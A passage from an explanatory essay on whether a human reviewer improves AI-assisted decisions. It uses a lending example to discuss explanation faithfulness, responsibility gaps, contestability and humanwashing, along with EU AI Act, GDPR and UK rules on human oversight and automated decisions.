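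This is right about errors of fact, but it doesn't cover cases where the model's reason is the problem. Suppose the model refused the applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the explanation cited her income, which was rather low and which the model had read correctly. The officer could check the income and would find nothing wrong. To catch the real fault, the officer would need a faithful account of what the model used. This supports Rudin's preference for models that are their own explanation, although the apartment experiments show that seeing a model's formula doesn't by itself make people better at catching errors.

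Post-hoc explanation methods also disagree with one another about the same output. Swamy and colleagues cite studies of more than 50 explanation methods, on data from criminal justice, healthcare and education, that found strong and systematic disagreement. Some methods give different results when rerun from a different random starting point. There is often no correct explanation to compare them with.

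The methods can disagree even when all of them work correctly, because they measure different things. Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone who has a low income or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. One method replaces each item in turn with a good value and checks whether the decision changes. It doesn't, because the other item is still enough for a refusal, so the method gives both items an importance of zero. Another method starts from a good applicant and adds the two faults in both possible orders. Whichever fault is added first causes the refusal, so each gets an importance of one half.

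An officer who sees only one of these scores will probably take it as the reason for the refusal. If she sees the zeros, she may conclude that income and credit history did not affect the decision and suspect a fault that isn't there. If she can choose between methods, she may choose the one whose scores support her own view. Either way, her confidence in the decision depends partly on which software the lender bought.

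### Rationales written by language models

Language models can explain an output in fluent prose, which is more pleasant to read than a table of weights. Whether the prose is easier to check depends on the task. In Fok and Weld's comparison, written rationales helped people with quiz and encyclopedia questions, where a reader can recognise a right answer or look at the source, but did not help them predict stock prices.

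The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study put people in a position close to that of someone reading a chatbot's reasons. One of the researchers wrote a short, polished argument for each answer, including the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an argument for its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence. If a model can argue equally well for any conclusion, its argument is little help to a reviewer unless it contains steps she can test.

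One response is to train models to write such steps. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and another judges whether they are correct. Training rewards the writer for solutions that are correct and easy to judge. Kirchner and colleagues describe a tension between a model's performance and how legible its solutions are to people, and report promising signs that the game can ease it.

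They also hope for methods that need few or no known answers, which would matter a great deal outside mathematics. A lender can find out whether its model read a payslip correctly, and could train the model to make its reading easy to check. The lender can't do the same for a decision to refuse a loan, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

### Reliance that builds up

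Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while a credit officer may use the same system for years. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared three kinds of chatbot help: instructions for doing the task, the answer alone, and both together. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

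If this holds in offices, a lender that measures only how fast its officers work will see an improvement at first and may not see the loss until the model fails. Spatola gives no figures in the article, so the size of the effect is hard to judge, but the effect fits the older finding that people stop watching a machine that is usually right. Spatola recommends that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which a first-day trial can't show.

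Incentives combined with immediate feedback can help people reject more of an AI's faulty advice, though still less than half of it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which 450 people answered questions with help from an AI that sometimes gave faulty advice. Those who earned a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether they were right rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. Because the experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

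### What a useful explanation requires

Fok and Weld borrow a set of conditions from research on how groups solve problems when a member with the right answer has to convince the rest. The group needs a common language for the problem and enough information to solve it. Members who couldn't have found the answer must know enough to recognise it. The member who has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to show that it is correct.

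Most of this carries over to a reviewer and a model. The payslip pointer works because the officer can read a payslip and the image is enough to establish the income. It would fail if she had only ten seconds per file, or if it pointed to a foreign tax form she didn't understand. She also needs a reason to look and the power to act on what she finds. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work.

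This suggests that the lender should show officers the source of each important figure, warn them when an application is unusual, and show the weights only on request. The lender can test whether this works by adding applications with known errors to the queue, some with explanations and some without, and counting both the errors that officers catch and the correct decisions they overturn. It should repeat the test after officers have used the system for several months.

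Flaws in a model's weights are better left to people who study the model as a whole. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments their model would misprice because they had read its formula and seen how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. Transparency helped the researchers find the model's weak points before anyone used it, even though it did not help participants who priced one apartment at a time.

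## Arguments from responsibility, dignity and the right to contest

A lender might have good reasons to employ credit officers even if they never corrected an error. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a person in the loop. They point out that lawmakers rarely say which role they mean, and that a regulator may want a person involved even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

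| Role | What the person does | Depends on catching errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Yes |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Yes |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for decisions | No |
| Dignitary | Shows respect for the people affected | No |
| Accountability | Bears the liability or the blame | No |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks | No |
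| Friction | Slows the system down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | No |
| Interface | Helps people to use the system | No |

The last four roles are weak reasons to keep people involved. A regulator could slow down automated trading by requiring a person to approve each trade, but a built-in delay would work just as well. Protecting jobs benefits the reviewer, but Crootof and colleagues warn that it may harm everyone else, for instance if human truck drivers cause more accidents than automated trucks would. A stand-in is only symbolic, and someone who only types an applicant's details into a system takes no part in the decision.

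More serious arguments for human involvement appeal to responsibility, dignity, contestability and legitimacy.

### Someone has to answer for the harm

The argument from responsibility has five steps.

1. When a decision does serious harm, somebody should be answerable for it.
2. People are answerable only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody who builds or runs a learning system can fully foresee or control what it does.
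4. A machine cannot be answerable.
5. So a person must make or approve each decision.

Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold the operator of a machine responsible as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody else controlled it either. Matthias concludes that society must give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

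The responsibility gap is narrower for a model that stays the same until someone retrains it. A lender can test such a model on thousands of old applications before using it. The lender can then estimate how many applicants the model will wrongly refuse, though not which ones, and it is answerable for deciding that this number was acceptable.

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to weapons that choose their own targets and explains why we can't blame the machine instead. Holding someone responsible means regarding them as a proper object of punishment or reward, and punishment only makes sense for someone who can suffer. We could dock a robot's wages or damage its parts, but this would only satisfy a wish for revenge unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but can't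 be held responsible for them.

Even if the first four steps are right, the fifth does not follow. Matthias himself dismisses it in a footnote about an automatic cancer test for places that have no pathologist. If every machine came with an expert to check it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This goes a little too far, since a machine can also save an expert's time. Sparrow thinks that human approval would solve the problem of autonomous weapons only for a while, because combat is becoming too fast for people to decide in time. He also doubts that approval removes the problem completely. If a fighter pilot decides to shoot at an aircraft because an AI system has wrongly marked it as an enemy, it is unclear whether one can still hold the pilot responsible.

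### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a signature can even put the blame on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer whose collision with another vessel in 2017 killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one. The Navy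 charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

Boeing likewise first blamed the pilots when two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found a design flaw in the flight-control software. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the software, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information.

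An office worker can also be a crumple zone. Suppose a credit officer has ninety seconds per file and signs a refusal that turns out to be discriminatory. The lender can point to her signature, although other people chose the model and set the pace. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the person in the loop responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. If the officer lacks these, an applicant who blames her is blaming the wrong person.

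### Control without a signature

The idea of "meaningful human control" offers a better way to close the gap. It comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons, and philosophers have since given it two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and would behave differently if those reasons or the facts changed. An image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow in the background does not meet this condition. It may classify every test photograph correctly, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The lender's model has a similar fault if it refuses a fruit picker in January but would have accepted her in July, since her ability to repay over the year is the same in both months.

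Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commander, who accepts it but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, so there is a gap in responsibility even though everyone meant well. Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice, as when a drunk driver could no longer control the car but could have decided not to drink.

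Neither condition requires anyone to approve single decisions. A weapon can, at least in principle, be under meaningful human control with no operator present at the moment of attack, and having an operator doesn't ensure such control. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that a system is good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why we can blame him.

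Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does, which would give victims somebody to hold to account. But accepting blame does not make a person deserve it. A director who signs for a model she has never studied and cannot stop is still a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she could not prevent. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* adds that somebody must have the power to suspend a system or require further review.

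So the argument from responsibility requires people who choose the system, set its limits and can stop it, but not a person in every decision. An interpretable model makes tracking much easier to check, because an expert can see that the model relies on snow. Tracing requires only that somebody understands the system's abilities and likely effects, and thorough testing can provide much of that understanding even if the model is opaque.

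### A judge who knows what prison means

The argument from dignity concerns the person at the receiving end.

1. Those who hold great power over people must respect them as persons.
2. Such respect includes judging them with some grasp of what the decision means for them.
3. A machine cannot grasp this.
4. So a person should make the decision.

A contributor to Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review recent work, similarly argues that courts owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can viscerally understand the boredom and violence of prison or the need that follows a loss of benefits. On this view, the person who hears the case must also decide it, so having people collect information for a machine to judge isn't enough. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable information, which changes the nature of the decision.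 They think algorithms aren't ready for the moral and emotional side of judging people and might never be.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weak version, the decision-maker has to do something for the people affected, such as consider their circumstances or let them object. Crootof and colleagues find the weak version more palatable. It is also easier to test, because we can check whether the decision-maker did these things.

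The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He finds several possible grounds for one insufficient, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reports that he instead proposes a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. This is a serious objection to the strong version. A judge who imprisons an innocent person also injures that person's dignity, however well the judge understands what prison is like. Human officials also treat people as files, and an officer with ninety seconds per application has no time to do otherwise.

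Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a right to accuracy does not address their concern. Somebody facing ten years in prison may want to tell their story to a person who could be moved by it, even if the sentence would have been the same. This seems right for prison sentences but much less convincing for loans, because most applicants probably want a fair answer quickly, and some would prefer not to explain their debts to a stranger.

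If we accept the strong version for the gravest decisions, a person must take part in each one and listen to the people affected. A reviewer who signs off a queue of outputs would not satisfy this requirement. A judge who decides from the hearing alone doesn't need the AI system to be interpretable, but a judge who uses its score needs to know enough about the score to decide how much weight to give it. Under the weak version, a system can make the first decision as long as the people affected can afterwards talk to somebody with the power to reconsider it.

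### A challenge needs reasons and a listener

Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. The argument from contestability runs as follows.

1. People should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them.
2. For this they need reasons, since nobody can answer grounds they don't know.
3. They also need a listener who can understand an unexpected objection and change the outcome.
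4. Only a person can be such a listener.
5. So a person must be available to hear challenges.

Michigan's unemployment agency gave people very little chance to contest accusations when it used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the system sent questionnaires to mailboxes people often didn't check, charged those who failed to reply with fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the system's findings were wrong. Among cases that a person had reviewed, 44% of the fraud allegations were still wrong. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Human involvement probably helps, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others and 44% is still a terrible error rate. Many of the accused could have pointed out the mistake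 themselves if the agency had made sure they knew about the accusation.

For an appeal to be fair, the reasons given to the applicant must be clear and faithful to how the model reached its decision. If a lender tells a refused applicant that her income was too low, when the model actually relied on her postcode, she will bring payslips and argue about the wrong thing. A reviewer checking a payslip may not need to know how the model reached its decision, but an applicant does if she wants to challenge it.

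The powers of the person hearing the appeal matter just as much. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) treats review and intervention as inseparable and sorts interventions by how much mental effort they take. The simplest is to reject the decision. A person can also modify it, change the data or threshold for that case, test what another rule would have done, or change the rule for certain future cases. Correcting a misread payslip may be enough to settle one appeal, but if the appeal reveals that the model treats every fruit picker's winter as a sign of financial trouble, the officer needs the power to change future cases, or at least direct contact with someone who has it. Herrmann thinks intervention should remain an exception, because a system that needs constant correction should be replaced or reconfigured.

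The fourth step is only partly true. A program can replace a monthly income of $420 with $4,200 and recalculate the score on its own. But an applicant may say that she fell behind because she was caring for her dying father, and the form may have no field for that. A language model could read a letter explaining this, but if it also judged the appeal, the lender would still need to decide in advance which excuses count, and someone would have to deal with the ones the lender didn't think of.

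Huq raises a different difficulty in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*. Individual appeals might increase the number of errors, for instance if it is mainly wealthy parents who object to their children's deservedly low grades and flawed human reviewers give in. The same could happen to the lender, depending on who appeals. Suppose its model refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Of those 100, 20 appeal, and so do 100 of the people it rightly refused. The officer reverses 75% of the wrong refusals appealed to her and 25% of the right ones. She corrects 15 errors and introduces 25, so the total rises from 100 to 110. If 40 of the wrongly refused applicants had appealed instead of 20, she would have corrected 30 errors and the total would have fallen to 95.

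Huq concludes that review should focus on the tool's overall performance and how to improve it. He is right that appeals alone can't keep a model accurate. But an audit that reduces next year's errors doesn't help someone wrongly refused today, and appeals can show auditors where to look. The calculation is also a reason to make appeals cheap and easy, so that they don't come mainly from people who know how to complain.

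Contestability therefore requires a person to hear appeals, but the first decision can be fully automatic. The system has to be interpretable enough to give true reasons for each decision. The applicant doesn't need to understand the whole model, though an advocate who suspects that it discriminates would need to.

### Decisions about values

Decisions about people involve value judgments. A model can estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay, but it can't settle how many good applicants a lender should turn away to avoid one default. The argument from legitimacy is that people have to make such choices in public matters, because the choices belong to those who have to live with them or to representatives they can remove.

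They may not have to make them case by case. Suppose a default is c times as bad as refusing somebody who would have repaid. The lender does least harm if it approves everyone whose probability of repayment is above

c / (1 + c)

A cut-off of 50% treats a default and the refusal of someone who would have repaid as equally bad, while a cut-off of 80% treats the default as four times as bad. Whoever sets the cut-off makes this judgment for all applicants at once, knowingly or not. A credit officer who decides each case on her own is less suited to making it, since nobody chose her to represent them and a colleague might weigh the two mistakes differently.

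Nobody can foresee every case when writing the rules. Crootof and colleagues imagine a medical system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but it fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions on moral grounds. Some people believe that only a person can say what ought to happen in such a case, and this is a good reason to have somebody who can make exceptions. But if reviewers adjust every decision to the individual, Crootof and colleagues warn, the system loses the fairness that comes from treating like cases alike. A person should therefore handle exceptions on referral or appeal, so that they stay rare.

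The argument from legitimacy thus mainly requires people to set and revise the rules, and it applies more strongly to courts and public agencies than to a private lender. It also requires more interpretability than the other arguments do. Legislators could read Rudin's three-rule list for bail decisions and debate whether courts should use it, which they can't do with a secret formula. They could still approve an opaque system based on measured results, such as its error rates for different groups, but they would be consenting to its past performance without knowing the rule behind it.

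### Does a person's presence make decisions seem fairer?

Experiments can show whether people accept a decision as legitimate, but not whether it is legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the origin of the data, whether gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party, influenced their judgment far more. An organisation that wants people to accept its decisions might therefore do better to change where its data comes from than to add a human reviewer.

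In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* finds strong evidence, from a growing number of studies, that adding a person makes people more comfortable with AI and more willing to see it used. This can happen even when the person's role is purely symbolic, which In-Mind compares to the picture of a credit card that appears when somebody pays by phone. Some studies asked people affected by AI decisions, and others asked members of the public to imagine that AI would soon be used in high-risk areas. People may react differently to an imagined refusal than to a real one, and being comfortable with AI is not quite the same as thinking its decisions fair.

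In-Mind uses two imaginary hospitals to illustrate the problem. Both plan treatments with the same AI system, DocBot, but one is fully automatic and the other has doctors review the plans. Suppose DocBot is right 90% of the time, as in one of In-Mind's examples. If the doctors approve everything, the plans at both hospitals are equally accurate, yet patients are likely to trust the second hospital more.

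Whether that extra trust is deserved depends on what patients believe the doctor does. In-Mind lists several beliefs that could explain the trust, each justified under different conditions.

| What patients may believe | When they are right |
|---|---|
| The doctor prevents bad plans | She corrects more errors than she introduces |
| She considers their circumstances | She has time to talk to them and may depart from the plan |
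| She can explain the plan | She knows the system's actual reasons |
| They could persuade her to change it | She has the authority to change it |
| She is accountable | She had the power, information and time to decide otherwise |

Patients can reasonably value a doctor who listens and explains, even if that doctor never catches an error, but they would be wrong to think this makes their treatment safer. The Regulatory Review suggests that people may eventually call for AI to make government decisions, and In-Mind predicts that attitudes will shift as people get used to more capable systems. An argument based only on people's current discomfort with AI could therefore weaken, but people would still need a working way to appeal decisions.

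### Humanwashing

A human presence makes people more comfortable, so organisations have a reason to advertise it whether or not it has any effect. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good they are for the environment. They think the phrase "human in the loop" obscures what people actually do and doesn't suit the decision systems now in common use. They build on Green (2021), who argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. The blame that an agency avoids may then fall on its human reviewer, as in Elish's crumple zone.

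Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who comes across the phrase "human in the loop" should ask whether the person takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence for that effect. If the person takes part in decisions without any evident effect, the use of the phrase is probably humanwashing. The paper doesn't measure how common the practice is, and the researchers call for surveys and workplace observation to find out how often reviewers override AI systems.

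The test works well for claims about safety, but it could be unfair to a reviewer whose job is to hear people out. Effects other than greater accuracy also count, and one can look for evidence of them too. A lender that advertises "a person reviews every application" could publish how long its officers spend on a file, how often they override the model, how many appeals succeed and whether successful appeals ever lead it to change the model. If the officers had no power to override the model, the advertisement would be humanwashing. A low rate of overrides would not by itself prove humanwashing, because the model might usually be right.

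## What the law asks of the person in the loop

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain systems effectively. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions made without any human involvement. British law now allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, and counts a person as involved only if the involvement is meaningful. These rules require that overseers can interpret the system's outputs or that affected people receive an explanation, but none of them requires the model itself to be interpretable.

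### The overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, these include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, so the rules cover the lender's model. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

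| What an overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the credit officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the provider tested the model on few seasonal workers, and she can see when refusals suddenly rise |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training or on-screen warnings remind her that people tend to follow the score |
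| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "65" is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can grant a loan that the model refused |
| Intervene in the operation or stop it safely | She can halt the model without losing the applications in the queue |

The duty to enable correct interpretation is the closest link between oversight and interpretability, but it concerns the output, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to consider. A provider could probably comply by supplying an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation and clear instructions. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists would go much further. Article 14 doesn't mention faithfulness, but an officer can hardly interpret an output correctly if the explanation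 misleads her about it.

The provision on automation bias is weaker. It calls for overseers to remain aware of the bias, but physicians trained in AI's weaknesses have still followed its wrong suggestions.

The officer could exercise all five abilities from on the loop, without approving every loan. Article 14 requires human approval in only one case, remote biometric identification, which includes systems that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

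A second person can help a good deal if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each would confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of false matches. If the same resemblance fools both, the figure stays close to 30%. Requiring both to confirm a match also means rejecting more true ones. If each wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, at least one of them rejects 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, again assuming independence. This is reasonable where acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one.

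The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 provides a partial substitute. Police who use AI to identify people in recorded material may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

### The lender's own duties

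*Article 26* of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, since authority gives an overseer causal power and training gives her some epistemic access. An officer with ninety seconds per file arguably lacks the necessary support, although the article sets no minimum review time.

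The lender must also monitor the model and keep its logs, normally for at least six months. If the lender has reason to think the model presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the model's use. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case.

Under Article 26, a financial institution that is subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. It still has to appoint competent overseers, but it doesn't need a separate monitoring scheme for its AI. Whether this is enough depends on how closely the institution examines individual models under its existing governance. A bank whose procedures are designed to keep it solvent may notice too many bad loans sooner than too many wrongful refusals.

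### Later dates, almost the same text

The lender does not yet have to meet the requirements of Articles 14 and 26. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), published by the privacy think tank FPF, lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as credit, hiring and education. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028.

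The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. One of the standards that providers are waiting for covers human oversight. In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) described this standard as still under development. The standard is supposed to turn the legal duties into engineering and management measures, including the skills that a deployer's overseers need.

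The Omnibus did not change the substance of these oversight rules. The Commission's consolidated text marks additions and amendments, and Article 14 has none. *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated Article 26, in which the duty to assign competent overseers is worded as before.

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained, so the change matters more for other employees, such as the manager who decides how many files an officer reviews per hour.

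Systems already on the market may remain exempt from the oversight rules for much longer. If at least one unit of a high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling the same model without additional obligations as long as its design stays the same, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A significant change to the design triggers the full requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline in August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old scoring model unchanged, even if its overseers would benefit from a redesign.

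### When the score is the decision

Data protection law already applies to the lender. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

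Baum and Laux argue that, under the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, it matters only whether a person was present in the decision chain, so an officer who clicks "approve" on everything might satisfy it but not Article 14 of the AI Act. The difference is smaller in practice, because under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

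The Court of Justice of the EU closed another way around Article 22 in *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could lose the protection of Article 22, because the bank would have a person in its process and the agency would not be making a decision.

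Suppose the lender in the running example buys its scores from such an agency. If the officer who interviews applicants regularly lends to people with poor scores and turns down people with good ones, the score probably doesn't count as the decision. Her colleague, who has ninety seconds per file, follows the score almost every time, so the agency has in effect made the decision before the file reaches him, even though he signs it. The agency then needs to come within one of Article 22's exceptions.

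The court did not say how often a lender has to follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. The share of cases in which officers depart from the score is useful evidence but not conclusive, since an officer may think carefully and still agree with a good score. A better indication is whether the officer has other information and the time to use it.

*SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company produced and another used. A lender that runs its own model can't blame an outside agency, and the question is whether its officers contribute meaningfully to the decision. The same evidence would help answer that question.

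### What the applicant may learn

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy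 against the person's right to an explanation.

The words "actually applied" legally require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A lender can't tell an applicant that she was rejected for low income if its model relied on her postcode.

The ruling can be applied to the fruit picker whose loan a simple concept model refused after it scored "income has collapsed" at 0.9. The lender would have approved the loan if that score had been below 0.2 and the other two concepts had stayed the same. A letter containing the model's formula would tell most applicants very little. A more useful letter would say that the model treated her low January deposits as a sign that her income had collapsed, and that she would otherwise have got the loan. This explanation is short and faithful to the model, and it would let her reply that fruit pickers earn little every winter.

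A large neural network makes this harder, because tests that change one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. The court did not prescribe a method or require a readable model, but a readable model makes it much easier to show which principles the lender applied.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person really makes. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* applies this right to decisions made "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender therefore still has a duty to explain when an officer is involved. An honest account of the system's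 role would have to make clear whether the officer weighed the score or merely confirmed it.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, its practical impact is likely to be limited, because the GDPR already gives a similar right in some cases and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. That may be too pessimistic for lending. If the officer with ninety seconds rubber-stamps the score, the applicant can rely on the GDPR, but if the officer who holds interviews makes the decision, Article 86 may be the main route to an explanation of the score's part in it. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants these explanations to enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 could require less than that, such as a list of three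 factors that doesn't show what would have changed the result.

It is uncertain whether applicants can already use Article 86. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), written before the Omnibus, gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The amended Article 113 postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so that date appears unchanged. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can claim the right before then.

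### Meaningful involvement in British law

Under the United Kingdom's amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. These provisions govern the police and other law enforcement bodies and have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Lenders come under the UK GDPR, whose new Articles 22A to 22D use the same test.

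Approving a decision by reflex no longer exempts it from the rules on automated decisions. At the same time, British law has become more permissive about decisions that nobody reviews. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains that the old rules prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects except under specific conditions. The new rules permit them if the organisation provides safeguards. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender may therefore refuse ordinary applicants automatically, as long as a person is available to intervene afterwards.

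The police can withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Human review is sensible here because a suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't point out its mistakes. The government can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. It could require real scrutiny or accept a brief check as sufficient.

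The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, consulted on it until 29 May, and plans to issue a statutory code of practice later. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that under the draft a reviewer must be active and trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement in its decisions, because the design comes before any actual case. So a lender whose staff tested a model for a year and then let it run unsupervised would be making solely automated decisions.

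The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule already set by a person, such as accepting or declining a payment by type of card. This makes sense for a shop's card reader but is harder to apply to lending. A computer that uses a one-page scoring rule written by a bank manager is arguably only applying that rule. If an algorithm learned the same rule from data, its use would look like an automated decision, although the applicant would get the same result and could read the same page.

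### What British organisations report

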